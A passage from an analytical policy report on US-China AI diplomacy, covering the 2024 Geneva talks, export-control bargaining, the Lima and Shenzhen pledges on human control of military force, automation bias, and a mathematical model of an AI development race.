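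| Other bodies present | Commerce Department | Ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the Cyberspace Administration, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office |
| Main position | AI must be safe, secure and trustworthy, and countries should build consensus on that basis | The United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and repression" in AI |
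| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

Neither summary gives a date for another meeting. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later wrote for Asialink that the Geneva talks had no significant results, though the two sides did identify critical areas of risk for further work, which he did not list. *U.S. and China Seek AI Agreement* quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University as saying at the time that the talks would be a success if they continued.

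The usual explanation for the poor result is that the two governments sent mismatched delegations. Singer, who helps run the Carnegie Endowment's work on Chinese AI, writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. McGuire is harsher, saying that the Chinese government "sent diplomats who complained". MacCarthy and Schonander also call the meeting a mismatch.

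The explanation is probably right about what each side wanted, but it oversimplifies who attended. Both governments list four Chinese bodies responsible for technology or industry among the participants. The lists name only the heads of delegation, so these bodies may have sent engineers, or officials from international departments who knew little about models. Chhabra and Center themselves held policy posts. All three accounts of the mismatch are American, and MacCarthy and Schonander also say that the Geneva talks focused on military uses of AI, which neither government's summary mentions.

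A more technical Chinese delegation might not have changed much. If Beijing's main concern was chips, it would have told even its best model testers to raise chips. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend that both governments send senior officials together with technical experts next time. That is sensible, but it would help only after the two governments had agreed on what to discuss. The Americans also brought a grievance, and used part of the meeting to accuse China of misusing AI.

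### The "chips for safety" bargain

Singer uses "chips for safety" to mean a deal in which the United States would ease its controls on advanced AI chips and China would commit to stronger safety measures. He writes that Washington rejected such a deal in 2024 and should reject it again. The published summaries of the Geneva talks include a Chinese protest about the controls but no Chinese offer, so it is unclear what Beijing would have given in return.

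The deal is attractive because each country has something the other badly wants. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and reports that Chinese companies and leaders call the controls the biggest constraint on their AI development. The United States has reason to care how Chinese laboratories test their models, because criminals anywhere can misuse a poorly protected one. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese testing for the most serious risks was "nowhere near" the level of the leading American laboratories.

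In a New York Times op-ed summarised by The Wire China, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that chip export controls had failed. He called for the United States and China to reach an agreement on AI safety, as Washington and Moscow did on nuclear weapons. In a later interview, quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, he said that China had built powerful AI despite the controls, so they were not something "we could never compromise on".

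If the controls have done little to slow China, though, Beijing has little reason to offer concessions for their removal. Mallaby's case works best if the controls make AI much more expensive for Chinese firms without keeping them far behind, because lifting them would then help China a lot and harm American security less. McGuire thinks the opposite is true. He estimates that the controls have materially slowed China despite their loopholes, and that closing the loopholes could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four.

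The most practical objection is that a safety promise made in exchange for chips would be hard to enforce. Beijing could break it the day after delivery and keep using the chips for years, and McGuire doubts that anyone could verify compliance. Washington could sell the chips in batches and stop if Beijing broke its word, but it would first have to detect the violation.

Another objection is that the deal could make AI less safe even if China kept its side. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, argued in a memo described by Domino Theory that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and so gains from the controls it defends, but its argument is plausible. The deal would improve safety only if its commitments added more caution than the closer competition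 removed.

MacCarthy and Schonander object to any trade. Their "parallel" approach excludes concessions, and they would discuss export controls elsewhere, if at all. A government that expects concessions for testing its models also has a reason to delay the tests until it gets them. But this argument assumes that Beijing would agree to keep export controls separate, and at Geneva it did not.

McGuire would go further and tighten the controls until Beijing felt threatened enough by American AI to want limits on both sides. Anthropic also favours tighter controls. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, criticised its memo, arguing that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and theft will make technical talks harder. His criticism applies to McGuire's plan as well. The record up to 2024 offers little support for that plan. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes Biden's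 policy as increasingly tight limits on chips, meant to create as wide a lead as possible. Under that pressure, Beijing came to Geneva to protest. McGuire can answer that the loopholes weakened the pressure, and nobody has tested the tighter controls he proposes.

Washington eventually eased some of the controls without getting any safety commitments in return. In 2025 the Trump administration reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, and presented the move as something to trade in wider negotiations. That December Trump announced that companies could sell China the H200, nearly six times as powerful, if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue, according to FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that opposed the sale. Beijing then held back its own companies from buying it. In remarks collected by Fudan University, Trump said on his way home from China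 in May 2026 that the Chinese had not approved H200 purchases because "they want to develop their own".

Both halves of the bargain now look weaker than they did in Geneva. The United States has already sold access to some of the chips it could have offered, and China has been slow to buy them. A deal over the most advanced chips is still conceivable, because as of May 2026 Washington had not agreed to loosen controls on them.

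### Why no second round followed

For a few months after Geneva, both governments expected to meet again. Sullivan met Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, near Beijing on 27 and 28 August 2024. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), they agreed to hold a second round "at an appropriate time". The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) is vaguer, mentioning only "next steps" on AI safety and risk. On 29 August, Sullivan told reporters that the two sides were working towards another round (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024).

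The Chinese ministry announced a second round of AI talks and a call between military commanders in the same sentence. The commanders held their call about two weeks later, but the AI officials did not meet again before Biden left office in January 2025.

The American election is the obvious explanation for this first part of the gap, but that is an inference. Chinese officials had good reason to wait for the result, and American officials had less and less authority to promise anything. A week after Geneva, RSIS, a research institute in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks (RSIS 2024). But Biden and Xi still made their statement on AI and nuclear weapons in Lima after Trump had won, so the election did not prevent all business on AI. Both governments seem to have cared less about a second round than about that statement.

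The reason there was no second round in 2025 is much better documented. The new administration did not want one. Gewirtz told ChinaTalk that Vice President JD Vance and other senior officials openly mocked AI safety, which made a dialogue about it a "non-starter". Gewirtz served the previous president and may be biased, but the new administration's public aims fit his account. *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) quotes the administration's stated goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

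Biden's officials, like Trump's, wanted the widest possible lead in AI, but they still flew to Geneva because they considered extreme AI risks real enough to discuss with a rival. By Gewirtz's account, Trump's officials came to share this view only in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic briefed them on Claude Mythos, a model that had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software.

The trade conflict probably made a second round less likely, though the evidence is circumstantial. Through 2025 the two governments fought over tariffs, and ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* lists the American priorities as a deal on TikTok, access to Chinese minerals and magnets, and an end to China's boycott of American soybeans. In the autumn China issued sweeping new export controls on rare earths, which chipmakers need. Senior officials have limited time, and AI safety would have had to compete with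 these disputes for it. But no official on either side appears to have blamed the tariffs for the lack of AI talks, and the same negotiators found time to discuss AI chips.

Beijing had its own priorities. According to Sheehan, the Chinese government first controls what people can say with a new technology, then spreads it through the economy, and only later deals with its wider social effects. With AI it had reached the second stage, with a campaign called "AI+" to bring the technology into factories and hospitals. Officials had not settled on a view of extreme risks. People involved in China's 2025 framework on AI safety told Sheehan in September of that year that these risks were on the agenda, but that they did not yet know what they thought about them. That may help explain why Beijing was in no hurry, though Sheehan does not claim that it caused the delay.

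### The Chinese account

Chinese officials and scholars tend to blame American policy. The day after the Geneva talks, Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) reported experts' view that China was open to cooperation and that American "hegemony" undermined it. In August 2024, Wang told Sullivan that national security needs clear boundaries, especially in economic matters, and urged him to end the suppression of Chinese technology. In Lima, Xi referred to "small yard, high fences", the Biden administration's own phrase for strict controls on a narrow range of goods.

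China had a serious argument beyond its demand for chips. Washington was asking it to help make AI safe while trying to keep it from having the best AI. Beijing could see a safety dialogue on American terms as another way to hold China back, since an American definition of a dangerous model might cover whatever China built next. In AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports exchanging test methods and incident reports, but says China would not accept a passive place in frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". She also warns that when each country seeks security through a technological lead, both may end up less secure.

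By this account, China remained willing to talk. It agreed to a second round in August 2024. In January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos for official talks to resume. The next month in Munich, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks.

The account is well supported for 2025, since even former American officials say Washington had lost interest. It is weaker for the months before. The phrase "at an appropriate time" committed Beijing to nothing, and appeals from scholars and retired diplomats do not show that their government proposed a date. Export controls shaped what Chinese officials said at the talks, but they cannot explain the gap on their own. American controls on the most advanced chips were in force when Beijing went to Geneva, when Xi agreed to the nuclear statement and when he accepted a new dialogue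 in May 2026.

### Whether it was a breakdown

"Lapse" is a better word than "breakdown" for what followed the Geneva talks, because "breakdown" suggests that something had been working. The one meeting produced no agreed agenda, no regular contacts between experts and no date for a second. Neither government announced that it was leaving the talks, whereas Beijing had publicly cancelled a list of military meetings in August 2022.

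The gap was also shorter than the "two year freeze" that AI Safety in China described, if contact between senior officials counts. Sullivan and Wang discussed AI three months after Geneva, and the presidents discussed it in Lima that November. Senior contact on AI then lapsed for about eighteen months, until Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Unofficial meetings continued throughout.

The two countries lost the chance to build a channel, and the value of that chance depends on what a second round would have been like. A round in late 2024, with the same instructions on both sides, would probably have repeated the first. There is a stronger case for regretting the lack of one in 2025, when Chinese agencies were starting to take extreme risks more seriously. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research laboratory, has since developed its own tests for these risks, with results that an Anthropic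 co-founder called similar to his company's. In 2024 the Americans had wanted to discuss extreme risks, but the Chinese officials were more interested in chips. The US government had stopped asking for that discussion by the time some people in the Chinese system were ready for it.

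## Human control over nuclear weapons and other military force

Six months after the Geneva talks, with no sign of a second round, Biden and Xi agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Scott Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 on a similar rule for major military action of any kind. Both understandings rely on human control, the principle that a person, not a machine, makes a given decision. None of the three presidents has explained how much a person must do to count as making the decision.

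### The wording agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House readout, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

After Geneva the two governments had published very different summaries, but this time their wording nearly matched. Beijing's main readout, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the one on military AI. A spokesperson's account posted a few hours later, the ministry's *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), includes both. The nuclear sentence does not mention AI, so readers had to infer the connection from the sentences around it. The state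 news agency Xinhua's *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024) made the connection explicit by adding "instead of AI".

Biden and Xi's promise covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but some accounts describe it more broadly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), for example, describes an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. Nuclear command and control is the whole system through which leaders learn of an attack, consult their advisers and send orders, including satellites, radars, communication links and planning software. Either country could let AI interpret its radar data and draft its war plans without breaking the promise.

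The United States had already made a broader commitment on its own before the Lima statement. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a matching commitment that year. The word "informing" matters because a false warning can mislead the person who decides. Neither the American nor the Chinese version of the Lima statement includes it, and it is not publicly known whether Washington asked for it.

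### How the two governments reached it

The agreement took longer than some American experts had expected, and the presidents did not reach it at their Woodside summit in November 2023. Before the summit, Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council staffer, predicted that any deal with China would be "low-hanging fruit" and thought nuclear command was an ideal candidate, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

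In early May 2024 Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, publicly invited China and Russia to match the American, British and French commitments. At Geneva later that month, the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic, according to four participants cited in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. In July Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in protest at US arms sales to Taiwan. In September it declined to endorse a Seoul summit document on military AI that contained a similar nuclear pledge. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* describes stalled nuclear talks and months of American pressure before Lima.

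Two months after Seoul, Xi accepted the sentence on human control over nuclear weapons. Reporters asked Jake Sullivan what had changed, according to The White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden’s Meeting* (2024). He replied, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today," and told them to ask Beijing about its reasons. In a later interview, he said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap.

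That explains China's reluctance better than its change of mind. Perhaps China thought it safer to agree on one sentence between presidents than to join a document other countries had drafted, or to enter arms control talks that might have touched on the size of its arsenal. Xi also wanted a smooth transition to the next US administration, and the pledge may have been an easy way to show goodwill. Both explanations are guesses. The Lowy Institute considered the sentence the one notable development in a US readout that otherwise largely repeated the previous year's.

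### What Bessent reported from Shenzhen

On 20 November 2026, the day after Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent described the second understanding to CNBC, using "SI" (super intelligence) for AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him putting the understanding in three ways:

- Humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes".
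- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation" should begin without a human being involved.

These three rules would allow different weapons. A rule that humans must take part in every military decision would prevent a warship's gun from firing automatically at an incoming missile. A ban on autonomy in major actions would allow the gun but might forbid a large swarm of drones that choose their own targets. A rule that a human must start each operation would allow both, as long as an officer had sent the swarm.

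Trump did not make clear which rule he and Xi had in mind. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal limits on AI. Asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. The next day he announced "joint guardrails" at a press conference. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that the White House did not respond to a request for more detail.

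The official Chinese readouts do not connect AI with military force. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and keep it "under human control". In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, which has the same sentence, Trump also lists super intelligence, alongside farm products and energy, as a field for more cooperation. At the White House in September, Xi had already called for AI to stay under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese readout of that summit does not mention military AI either. Trump had posted beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is".

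VOA noted that no written statement from Shenzhen contains the pledge. Xi may have said something in private that his officials chose not to publish, or Bessent may have heard a general remark about human control and given it a military meaning. But Beijing put the nuclear pledge in its main readout soon after the Lima meeting, so leaving this one out suggests that it does not consider itself bound by Bessent's version. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* points out that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments have also yet to decide which actions count as major.

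### Where AI enters a military decision

Armed forces reach a decision to use force in several steps, and AI can affect all of them.

| Step | What AI can do | How a person can be present without really deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Pick out objects in radar, satellite or sonar data | An officer never sees what the software filtered out |
| Warning | Classify an object as a threat and raise an alarm | An officer sees a label and a confidence score, but no raw data |
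| Target selection | Rank targets and match weapons to them | An officer approves a long list too quickly to check any entry |
| Recommended options | Compare possible responses and predict their results | A commander chooses only among options that the software produced |
| Authorisation | Draft the order and check it against the rules | A commander approves because there is no time to find grounds for refusing |
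| Launch | Time, route and guide the weapon | A crew carries out a valid order without knowing what it was based on |

The Lima statement clearly covers the authorisation of a strike but does not mention the earlier steps, which determine what the person authorising it believes. Software that recommends options may also favour escalation, a possibility researchers have tested in simulated wars.

Time pressure is one reason a person may have little real influence. Another is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when better evidence is available. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flying task with fully reliable gauges. Some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about two times in three, even though the gauges showed it was mistaken.

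Trained military crews have made the same kind of mistake as the students. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air defence system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the military had trained Patriot operators to trust the software.

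People can also make mistakes by ignoring a machine that is right. In July 1988 some of the crew of the USS Vincennes reported that an Iranian airliner was descending towards the ship, although the ship's computers had correctly recorded it as climbing. The crew shot the airliner down, killing 290 people.

The best-known success of human judgment came at the warning step. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, and ground radar had not detected any. Petrov had no authority to launch weapons, so a government could replace an officer in his position with software and still comply with the Lima statement by leaving the final order to its president.

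### An illustration: eight minutes to respond

The numbers in this example are invented. A warning system reports missiles that do not exist. The president's advisers believe she must respond within eight minutes or lose her own missiles on the ground. The AI analysis takes four minutes and the briefing takes two, which leaves her two minutes to decide.

She is free to refuse, but to have good reason to, she needs evidence that does not come from the same software. Suppose a separate radar station could provide it in three minutes. If her staff contact the station only after the briefing, the evidence will arrive a minute too late. She will still make the final decision, as the Lima statement requires, but all her information about the attack will come from the software.

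She may also misjudge the odds. Suppose the system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. It would be easy to conclude that an alarm is 99 per cent certain. But if the chance of a real attack on a quiet day is one in 100,000, false alarms are about ten times as common as true ones, and the probability that this alarm is real is only about 9 per cent:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.09

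In a severe crisis, with the chance of attack at one in 1,000, the same alarm would be about 91 per cent likely to be real. A person who knows the political situation can make this adjustment if she has time to think. She can also get it wrong, for example by mistaking a rival's military exercise for preparations to attack.

The president's staff could give her more real control by contacting the radar station as soon as the alarm sounded, because its answer would then arrive in the third minute. If faster software also cut the analysis from four minutes to one, she would have five minutes to decide instead of two. AI can therefore strengthen human control, which is a good argument against banning it from warning systems altogether. But it does so only if military planners leave the extra time to the president, and they may prefer to use it to strike sooner.

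The time a leader has to respond to a nuclear attack depends partly on where the missile is launched. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. Detecting the launch and briefing the leader take up some of those minutes. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president would have six minutes to decide.

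The deadline also depends partly on policy. A state whose submarines could retaliate after an attack does not have to launch on a warning, but the United States has long kept the option. China traditionally planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, but the Pentagon believes China is moving towards "early warning counterstrike", in which its missiles would launch before the enemy's landed. The Pentagon's 2025 report on Chinese military power estimates that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds, and that an alert can reach a command centre within three to four minutes. If both governments gave up launching on warning, their leaders would probably gain more control than they would from any rule about software.

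### American rules and Chinese doctrine

Written US policy on nuclear weapons still goes further than the Lima statement. Weeks before the Lima meeting, the Biden administration issued a memorandum, cited in Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, that barred officials from using AI to remove the human from actions critical to informing or executing a president's nuclear decision. In December 2024, Congress added a statement of policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out such a decision.

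For other weapons, the main rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, which the Biden administration revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It does not ban these weapons, but senior officials must review most of them before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt from this review.

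Bessent's broadest version of the Shenzhen understanding, which requires a human in any military decision, would be stricter than this directive. Taken literally, it would also rule out the automatic guns that both navies already use against incoming missiles, so neither government can have meant it that way. His narrowest version, which requires a human only in decisions to start major operations, would probably change nothing in American practice.

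Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to acquire autonomous weapons faster. On 30 September 2026, six days after Xi's talks at the White House, Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of drones and other robotic systems across the armed forces. The Pentagon will need legislation from Congress and hopes to establish the command by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will bring operators and private companies together to adapt new systems quickly. The Pentagon plans to test these systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat (Military Times, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*).

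The urgency comes largely from the war in Ukraine, where drones cause an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Using drones in large numbers also makes human control harder, because one officer cannot judge each target for thousands of them. The officer can choose the area, the time and the kind of target, and leave the rest to software. That would satisfy a rule requiring a human to start an operation, but many people would not call it human control over each use of force.

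Some members of Congress want more than a presidential understanding. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills meant to preserve human accountability and judgment as the military adopts AI, and to protect soldiers' skills. Frudd reports that Congress has not passed either bill. Such a law would bind American commanders, unlike Bessent's statements in his interview.

China publishes much less about its rules. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. Kitsch Liao told VOA that the PLA has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. Elsa Kania's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) documents that some Chinese military theorists go further and expect combat to become too fast for human commanders to follow, though their predictions are not official policy.

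The PLA also has a strong reason to keep people in charge, because the Communist Party insists on controlling its armed forces. Party leaders reportedly won't let senior officers take a crisis call from abroad without approval, so they are unlikely to want software acting on its own. But the same distrust could make them favour machines over officers for carrying out orders, since machines have no political loyalties that might lead them to disobey.

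The two governments may define "autonomous" differently. In UN discussions in 2018, China narrowly defined the weapons it objected to. Among other criteria, they had to be impossible to switch off once started. A drone that chooses its own targets but can be switched off is an autonomous weapon under the American definition but not the Chinese one. If Xi and Trump did agree in Shenzhen that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, they may have understood that commitment differently.

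### Whether the pledges matter

Critics can fairly object that the Lima pledge required neither country to give anything up, since nobody was planning to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. Sullivan himself told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of this happening.

Still, a state could have a motive to automate. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to a few officers in a bunker if they lost contact with the leadership and sensors detected nuclear explosions. The Soviets kept people in the system, but they built it because they feared a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and worries about American missile defences, so it may come to feel that fear more strongly than Washington does. The pledge also seems to have had some political downside for Beijing,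 which withheld it for a year.

Verification is a more serious problem. A satellite can photograph missile silos, but it cannot show whether an officer questioned an AI system's recommendation or accepted it at once. Even the records of an actual strike might show only that someone pressed "approve". Engineers can change software minutes after an inspector leaves. Neither government would allow such an inspection anyway, because an inspector who understood a nuclear command system well enough to check it would also know much about how to disable it.

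The need for verification depends on the weapon. No leader wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so each has a reason to keep the Lima pledge even if nobody is checking. In a conventional war, a commander who waits for human approval may lose ships to an enemy who does not, and each side will suspect the other of cheating. The Shenzhen understanding therefore needs verification far more than the Lima pledge does, but it has no agreed text against which anyone could check compliance.

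Sullivan defended the Lima statement by saying that "you need to start somewhere" with basic principles and build from there. Very little followed while Biden was in office, and Sullivan admitted in Lima that he had no assurance that Trump would carry the agreement forward. If Bessent's account is accurate, Trump went further and extended the principle to conventional forces. That would be the best sign that the norm survived a change of government, although Trump's officials may have reached the idea independently.

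A public commitment can also help people inside a government. An American officer who opposes automating a warning post can cite it, and a senator can ask about it at a hearing. The effect is probably weaker in China, where few outsiders can question the PLA. In both countries, the effect depends on having a text to cite, but the Shenzhen understanding so far consists of a Treasury secretary's remarks on television.

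The two governments could make such pledges easier to judge without opening their command systems to each other. They could state which steps require a person, how much time that person must have, and whether the evidence must include data from a second, independent sensor. They could also describe how they train officers to recognise a false alarm. Either government could lie, but intelligence agencies or defectors can contradict a specific lie more easily than a vague principle.

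Washington could begin by asking Beijing to publish Bessent's sentence. An early opportunity would be the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi were due to meet again, according to AsiaOne. If Beijing refused, American commanders would at least know not to rely on the pledge.

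## A model of the AI race and simulated crises

There are only a handful of past crises from which to judge whether talking to a rival makes AI less dangerous, and none involved advanced AI. Some researchers have instead built mathematical models of a race to develop AI, and others have had AI language models play rival leaders in a crisis. In the mathematical models, talks can lower or raise the danger, depending on what the two sides learn from them. The simulations with language models are more recent, and most were not designed to test communication.

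### A race in which caution costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses how much effort to put into safety, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Only the winner's safety affects the outcome. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working as intended and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Theorists still cite the paper, for example in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026).

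A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much each team minds a rival winning. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two developers, and both know that one leads the other in capability by an amount D. The leader chooses safety s. The laggard can still win, but only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D, which makes up for the gap. It compares two payoffs:

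- If it overtakes, it wins with safety of about s − D, so its expected payoff is s − D.
- If it stays behind, the leader wins with safety s, so the laggard's expected payoff is s(1 − e).

The laggard therefore chooses not to overtake if s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader can choose a safety level of up to D/e without being overtaken, or full safety if D/e is greater than 1. This is the level Armstrong and colleagues give for the leader when everyone's capability is public.

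With a lead of 0.2, if each side thinks the other's victory would be as bad as a disaster (enmity e = 1), the leader can set its safety no higher than 0.2 without giving the laggard a reason to overtake it, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If enmity is 0.4, the leader can raise its safety to 0.5, and the chance of disaster falls to 50 per cent. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Staying behind is also worth 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6), so the laggard gains nothing by taking the extra risk. Once enmity falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe.

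Nobody can measure enmity between governments on a scale from 0 to 1, so these percentages are not forecasts. The fraction D/e is more useful because it shows that halving the enmity improves safety as much as doubling the lead. This gives some support to both sides of the argument over export controls. McGuire wants to widen the American lead, and in the model a wider lead lets the leader be more careful. But if tighter controls doubled both the lead and the enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would not change. The model cannot show whether controls have that effect on Chinese leaders.

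### When knowing more about a rival raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the risk in three cases: when no team knows any team's capability, including its own; when each team knows only its own; and when every team knows everyone's. Their most surprising result is that the risk is never higher, and usually much lower, in the first case than in the other two. They admit that it may seem odd for a team not to know its own capability, but argue that AI developers in 2013 were close to that position because they knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was or which route would solve it.

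A team that does not know its position in the race cannot tell whether a cut in safety would win the race or be wasted. But if a team knows it is slightly behind, it can work out how small a cut would put it in front, and the leader has to cut its own safety to prevent this. With full enmity, a leader with a known lead of 0.05 has a safety level of only 0.05. A large known lead allows more caution, but on average this does not make up for the danger of close races.

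The table applies the paper's formulas to two developers. In the paper, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and some maximum. When the maximum is high, capability decides most races, and a team gains relatively little by cutting corners on safety.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody's capability is known | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if everyone's is known |
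|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0% | 16% | 19% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0% | 52% | 35% |

Suppose that before any talks each developer knows only its own capability, the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1. The risk is then 33 per cent. Talks that only reveal capability raise the risk to 42 per cent. Talks that also reduce enmity to 0.4 lower it to 19 per cent, and talks that reduce enmity to 0.4 without revealing capability lower it to 16 per cent. Whether talks that reveal capability raise or lower the risk overall therefore depends on how much they also reduce enmity.

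Revealing capability can also lower the risk. In the last row, where both enmity and the importance of skill are low, it cuts the risk from 52 to 35 per cent, an exception that Armstrong and colleagues point out. A team that can see it is ahead of a fairly friendly rival can slow down, but without that information even a weak team skimps on safety in case it is behind.

An American official who wants to convince Chinese officials that a new model is dangerous may have to show what it can do, and the Chinese officials may conclude that they are closer to matching it than they thought. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which the two sides would need for any agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing is likely to promote secrecy and make it harder for the public to debate the risks.

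The worry about revealing capability is probably weaker for the United States and China than in the model. Companies release many of their AI models and outsiders test them, so both governments can already estimate the gap in capability. Officials would reveal the most by discussing unreleased models, but they could exchange emergency contacts or describe a fault without discussing those.

### What the race model leaves out

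Each team in the 2013 model chooses its level of safety once, but real developers can watch each other for years and become more cautious when others do. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into rounds and makes safe development slower and more expensive. It also distinguishes short races from long ones. In that model, only the unsafe developer bears the risk it takes, while in the 2013 model a disaster is equally bad for everyone. Most harms from AI fall between these two cases, and a government may care less about a disaster that it expects to happen mainly to its rival.

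The two-developer example also treats each country as a single team, although several companies compete within each. With five teams instead of two, a maximum capability of 2 and full enmity, the risk when everyone's capability is known rises from 42 to 67 per cent. Better relations between governments would not remove the rivalry between American companies. Developers also compete outside the United States and China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) in 37 countries, including several run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

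In the model, a team always gives up speed to become safer, so one team cannot help another become safer without slowing it down. In reality, a cheaper way to test AI systems could make both sides safer without changing who is ahead.

The model's most important omission is communication. The teams cannot send messages, lie or sign agreements. The theorist represents talks by lowering the value for enmity or changing what the teams know. The model shows what would follow if talks reduced enmity, but historical and experimental evidence is needed to determine whether they do.

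### Whether restraint needs trust

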